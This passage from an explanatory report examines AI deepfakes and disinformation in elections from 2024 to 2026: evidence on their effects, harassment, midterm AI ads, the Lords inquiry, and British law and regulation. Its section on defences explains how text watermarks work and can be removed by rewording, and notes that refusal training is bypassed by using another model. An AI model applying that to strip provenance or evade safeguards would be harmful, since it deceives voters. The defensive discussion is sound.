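The case against a large effect is weaker for turnout and small elections. The study of 1.7 million voters found slight effects on who turned out. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates, though they see no reason why it would do better than other content there. Council elections often have little such information. Stockwell told MPs that voters may be more open-minded in local contests and that fewer fact-checkers watch them, so the risk to results is higher.

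### Harm that vote totals would not show

Chadwick and Jennings expected the effects of AI fakes to be gradual and subtle. They thought the "nothing to see here" conclusion that became fashionable after the election was as unhelpful as the earlier predictions of doom. CETaS takes a similar position. It found no conclusive effect on any major election in 2024 but warned of damage to public trust and to the people depicted in the fakes.

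The strongest evidence is of harassment. Stockwell's team saw online abuse of politicians rise after fakes of them appeared. People also made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it left them distressed. Stockwell worries that this will deter women from standing. That would affect elections by changing who is on the ballot, and comparisons with opinion polls would not show it. The sceptics largely agree. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, argue that the focus on swayed voters has drawn attention away from the harassment of women and minorities.

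AI's effect on trust is harder to assess. CETaS observed people online who could not tell whether election material was real, but this doesn't show how many were confused, or for how long. Margetts reports that 58% of people "almost never" trusted politicians to tell the truth in a tight corner, up 19 points since 2020, but she doesn't think AI is the root cause. The claim that AI reduced trust needs the same proof of cause as the claim that it changed votes.

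The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. In the best-known case of 2024, a viral claim held that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris's plane were AI fakes because the crowd had no reflection in the aircraft. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was at an angle and that thousands of people had been there. The case is an imperfect example, because her opponents could use the claim to deny her popularity but nobody was escaping blame for misconduct. In Britain, social media users decided that a real Reform UK candidate was an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. These cases show that fear of fakes can discredit something real, but not that politicians have often got away with wrongdoing by calling genuine evidence fake.

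If fear does part of the damage, warnings can add to it. More than 90% of people in the Turing survey worried that deepfakes would increase distrust or manipulate opinion, while 6% remembered seeing one. The Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025) summarises a March 2024 meeting at which experts found no clear evidence that deepfakes significantly affect how people vote, but thought that awareness of them can reduce trust in institutions, especially the media and government. Wooldridge risked adding to this distrust when he asked a television audience of schoolchildren whether they could still believe their eyes. But even Simon and Altay allow that overreacting may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

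### From the US election of 2024 to the UK elections of May 2026

According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, CETaS found far more viral AI disinformation in the 2024 US presidential campaign than in the European campaigns, but still called the amount "relatively moderate". The US disinformation included fake celebrity endorsements and bots imitating voters, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. One trend that Stockwell (2025) identifies in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* is that some fakes in 2025 were aimed more directly at turnout.

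A clear case occurred in Ireland that October, when a deepfake video showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled. It also urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly still won the election. Mortimer (2026) notes in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that a fake video the same month showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK.

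In a poll of 2,005 adults for the think tank Demos, 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician in the run-up to the British local and devolved elections of May 2026 (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). But when the Electoral Commission, which regulates British elections, used AI to scan about three million social media posts, the software flagged only 147. Staff judged ten of those seriously misleading (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said they had no "giant effect".

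Both can be true, because millions of people can see the same post and the poll asked about a much wider range of material, which would include joke videos. In *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026), the politician people most often reported seeing in a deepfake was Donald Trump, who was not a candidate in the UK. Another 39% weren't sure whether they had seen a deepfake. Exposure has very likely grown from 6% in 2024, although the two surveys differ too much to say by how much. The number of dangerous fakes still seems small, at least among those that a scan of social media can find.

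Rangarajan was more worried about the next election. He thought a British version of the Connolly video would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly's victory is some evidence against that, but she might have won by more without the video, and a smaller shift in votes could change the result of a close contest.

### The US midterms of November 2026

US political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large partly because spending in 2024 was so low, at less than $50,000 according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising.

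By 11 October the group had identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose this (Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Two of the researchers attributed this to a patchwork of state laws (Franz and Ridout (2026), *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*). Some of the undisclosed AI was harmless, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage, but some was not. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave.

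Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Javaid's (2026) conclusion in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* fits what the sceptics would have predicted. But the results can't establish that the ads failed to sway voters, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, warned that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI-generated, and that other voters may stop believing anything.

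Most of this spending has little to do with what Wooldridge feared. He was concerned about covert disinformation, whose readers don't know that a campaign or a foreign government is involved. The Paxton ad made a real person appear to say invented words, so it was a deepfake and arguably disinformation, but viewers could find out whose campaign it served, and Talarico saw it and answered it. Advertising totals leave out covert disinformation, so the rise from $50,000 to $187 million doesn't measure how far Wooldridge's warning has come true.

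A better match came to light that October, when OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, write articles under their names and try to place almost 100 of them with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how some legitimate outlets published them. This went further than CopyCop because the stories had the reputation of real publications behind them, which Simon and Altay thought AI could not easily supply. The operation was hardly on an industrial scale, and there is no evidence that it changed any votes. But OpenAI could discover it only because the operatives had used ChatGPT, and they would not have left OpenAI the same evidence if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

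## What responses has he supported, and what has been done?

Wooldridge thinks people are afraid of the wrong things, and the remedy he has pursued most visibly is public education. Before the 2023 Christmas Lectures, he told BBC Science Focus that his young audience would be the first generation to grow up with tools like ChatGPT, and that all he could hope to do was prepare them to go in "with their eyes open". The University of Oxford attributes his books, festival talks and media interviews to a "desperate need for informed voices" in the debate about AI.

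He also wanted GPT-5 to admit when it did not know something, which is in effect a request for developers to design better models. Such a model would misinform fewer people by accident, but it would not hinder someone who deliberately asks for a false story.

In his May 2023 warning to the Guardian, Wooldridge mainly described the problem. The detailed proposals on labels, platforms and election offences have come largely from others, including a parliamentary committee he advised.

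### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee investigated large language models in the second half of 2023, with Wooldridge as its specialist adviser. An adviser helps members understand the evidence but does not sign the report, so the conclusions are the committee's.

At a hearing that September, members asked four witnesses which dangers were already present. Stuart Russell takes existential risk much more seriously than Wooldridge does, but he also listed disinformation as "the number one risk" among immediate ones, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, thought that people already distrust text more than pictures or voices, and that the problem with text was mostly how much of it someone could produce.

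Lyric Jain, who founded the counter-disinformation company Logically, said that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent $10 million to $20 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and that experts believed somebody could now repeat it for about $1,000. The $1,000 estimate is probably too low. Jain's company sells protection against this threat, and it is much easier to produce text for $1,000 than to reach an audience.

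The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54), in February 2024. It concluded that the most immediate security danger was that the models would make existing malicious activity, including disinformation, easier and cheaper. It asked the government to work with industry to expand existing defences quickly, and to report on its progress, focusing particularly on the coming elections. The committee thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years, though it could not rule one out, and it thought extinction was even less likely.

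The committee also called for better early warning of catastrophes such as biological attacks and for mandatory safety tests on the most powerful models, as its chair, Baroness Stowell, told the Lords in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). But Lord Knight, who joined the committee later, described the report as finding that ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". That is close to Wooldridge's complaint about distraction, though nobody outside the committee can tell how much of that finding came from him.

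The Conservative government took up some of the committee's suggestions about its register of AI risks. For elections it relied mainly on the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which it had set up in 2022. By the time of the Lords debate on 21 November 2024, the election had passed and Labour was in office. Stowell was still asking for an assurance that any new safety tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. Her opening speech concentrated on competition, proportionate regulation and copyright. She listed risks including cyberattacks, child abuse images and terrorist instructions, but did not mention disinformation, perhaps because the quiet election had made it seem less pressing.

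### Watermarks, labels and detectors

In *Deepfake Defences*, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, sorts the possible responses into four groups: prevent, embed, detect and enforce. Prevention includes training models to refuse harmful requests, but someone can get around this by choosing a different model. Embedding means adding a watermark or label to AI content when a program makes it.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words, and a text watermark works by influencing those choices. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half in a new way at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 of them, give or take seven, so a count of 140 is almost conclusive evidence of a watermark. In a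 20-word post, the same proportion is 14 favoured words, which about one human post in 17 would reach by chance.

A watermark works better on a long article than on short social media posts. An operator can also remove it by having a second model reword the text. Developers have to add the watermark, and someone running a downloaded model can choose not to.

A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file, listing which camera or program made it and how it was later edited. If somebody alters the file, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot usually loses the record, and a missing record proves little as long as most genuine pictures lack one too. An intact record also can't show that a caption is true, so an old photograph presented as today's news would still pass. Provenance labels are probably more useful for confirming real material than for exposing fakes. A politician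 would find it harder to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated if the camera had signed it.

Labelling still has supporters despite these limits. In *Something AI Should Tell You*, Fisher (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that public platforms must begin by labelling AI-made material. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) wants the law to make large platforms, search engines and AI systems use consistent labels that work across services. In June 2026 the Bishop of Leicester asked ministers to press for common international standards, since a fake made in one country can inflame communities in another within hours (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes*, 2026). The case for labels is reasonable, but honest users will apply them more reliably than propagandists, and if labels become common, people may assume that anything unlabelled is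 real.

Detectors are meant to catch AI-generated material that nobody has labelled. They learn the traces that known AI programs leave in a picture or a voice, and they fall behind because new programs leave different traces. Social media sites compress files, which blurs these traces, and a careful forger can test a fake on a public detector before posting it.

Detection is also difficult because fakes are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine posts, a scan of three million posts would produce about 30,000 false alarms. The Electoral Commission's scan of that size in May 2026 flagged few enough items for staff to check every one, and Ball reports that the commission referred the seriously misleading ones to social media companies or the police. This suggests that detection can work when people review the results and look for a narrow class of harmful falsehoods rather than everything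 made with AI.

*Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, a workshop report from the UN agency ITU, recommends that the burden of proof should not fall on consumers, who mostly bear it now.

### Media literacy

Teaching people to judge what they see is the response closest to Wooldridge's own work. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, only 3% of British adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Lessons in spotting visual flaws would probably not raise that figure for long, because the flaws disappear as the programs improve. They would help even less with AI-written stories, which readers in the Turing Institute's experiment could not distinguish from human work.

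Lessons in checking who published a claim, and whether a reliable source has confirmed it, should stay useful for longer. In trials, short courses of this kind have made people somewhat better at telling true news from false, but the benefit tends to fade within weeks. Some courses have also made people more suspicious of true stories, which matters in Britain because distrust is already high there. Four fifths of people in the YouGov poll were concerned about political misinformation, and 27% of those said it had affected how likely they were to vote.

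Full Fact wants media literacy taught throughout the school curriculum, with long-term funding, and a legal duty on large online services to provide it. Schools have a new reason to start early because the government's Representation of the People Bill would lower the voting age to 16, though an amendment listed in the House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would keep it at 18 for Commons elections. If the bill passes with the voting age still set at 16, everyone in the intended audience of Wooldridge's Christmas Lectures will be old enough to vote by August 2029, the latest date for the next general election.

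### Defences against AI swarms

Labels and lessons are not much help against a swarm, because it deceives through the number of people who seem to agree rather than through any one post. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts, such as hundreds of supposed strangers taking up a new claim in the same order each time. They also propose testing platforms against simulated swarms and creating an "AI Influence Observatory" through which researchers in different countries would share evidence.

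Looking for coordination is a better approach than looking for AI text, since a swarm has to coordinate to work. But football fans and legitimate campaigners also coordinate, and a well-built swarm would vary its timing. Outside researchers can't look for coordination without the platforms' data. Full Fact wants the government to use powers in the Data (Use and Access) Act to give researchers that access.

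Schroeder and colleagues also suggest letting users prove that they are human without revealing who they are, and restricting the money that accounts can earn from fake engagement. Proof of humanity would make a thousand false identities much more expensive, although an operator could still pay real people to lend their accounts. Restricting earnings would deter people who spread falsehoods for profit, but not a government that does so for political ends.

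### British law in late 2026

Britain has no specific offence of making a political deepfake. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children, but gives them no general duty to remove political falsehoods. Mortimer reports that the only deepfakes of politicians that would probably break the Act are sexualised ones. That seems right for most home-made fakes. A fake made for a foreign state is different, because platforms must also act against illegal foreign interference. However, investigators could rarely prove a state's involvement before polling day.

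A politician can sue for defamation, but suing is expensive and difficult when the account is anonymous. George Freeman, the Conservative MP shown defecting to Reform UK, went to the police instead, and they told him the video did not meet the test for a crime.

The most relevant election offence is in section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which bans false statements about a candidate's character or conduct made to affect the result. Parliament wrote it for printed leaflets, and it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a statement, according to Full Fact's *Second reading briefing*. The Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that examined candidates' security, both want the law to cover manipulated material explicitly. That change still might not have helped Freeman, whose seat had no election under way.

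The law as written covers false information about voting better. The offence of undue influence includes deceiving someone about how an election is run, so it should apply to a false polling date whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Full Fact has asked the government to confirm this in formal guidance, and to amend the offence if it does not apply.

Peers first tried to go further before the 2024 election. An amendment to the House of Lords' *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) would have made it an offence to make or share political deepfakes, with up to five years in prison for the most serious cases, and added the offence to the Online Safety Act's list of priorities. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved that May.

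The Representation of the People Bill has given them another opportunity. MPs considered it at report stage on 2 September 2026, according to Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026) reports that the Lords sent it on to its next stage after a debate on 14 September. The bill was still in committee in the Lords at the end of November. Much of the argument is about money in politics. Kambo (2026) reports in *Loose ends* that the government alone has tabled almost 300 amendments, many of them on donations.

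On 30 November several peers called for a ban on AI-made fake video and audio of politicians. The government refused, saying there is no "reliable" way of telling what is real online. This is a good argument against making platforms remove every fake automatically, but a weaker one against a criminal offence, since a court would not have to rely on a detector. Freeman knew he had not defected, and other evidence could confirm it. Satire is the harder problem, because a badly written ban could also outlaw the video of Nigel Farage in Minecraft.

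Full Fact has made a narrower proposal, under which campaigners who alter a political figure's voice or image would have to state that they had done so, who was promoting the material and on whose behalf, or face civil penalties. The Electoral Commission has suggested that platforms require labels on AI-modified content during election periods. Both measures would suit openly published campaign adverts like those in the American midterms, but would not deter the anonymous operator Wooldridge described, who has no reason to obey a labelling rule.

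In July 2025, after an inquiry prompted by the riots of summer 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Online Safety Act did too little about legal but harmful misinformation. It called for legislation to cover generative AI services. Ministers replied that the Act already applied to AI-generated content.

The most practical change has come from the Electoral Commission, which is building on its May 2026 pilot. It wants to tell candidates and parties about a significant deepfake within three hours of its appearance, roughly the time one takes to go viral. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, describes the system as "perpetrator neutral", because tracing whoever made a fake can take months. Candidates would have to respond themselves. This could work well against a fake video of a candidate withdrawing, but it would be less effective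 against stories sent privately to small groups, which a scan of public posts won't find.

Rangarajan doubts that the commission is the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and he considers the laws he has to apply, from 1983 and 2000, very out of date. He also said that Britain currently has "no legislative solution" for a platform that favours one political viewpoint in its recommendations. The commission thinks it has detected signs of this during a British election campaign. Such recommendations could make voters believe that their neighbours had changed their minds even if nobody wrote anything false, so a deepfake ban would not solve the problem.
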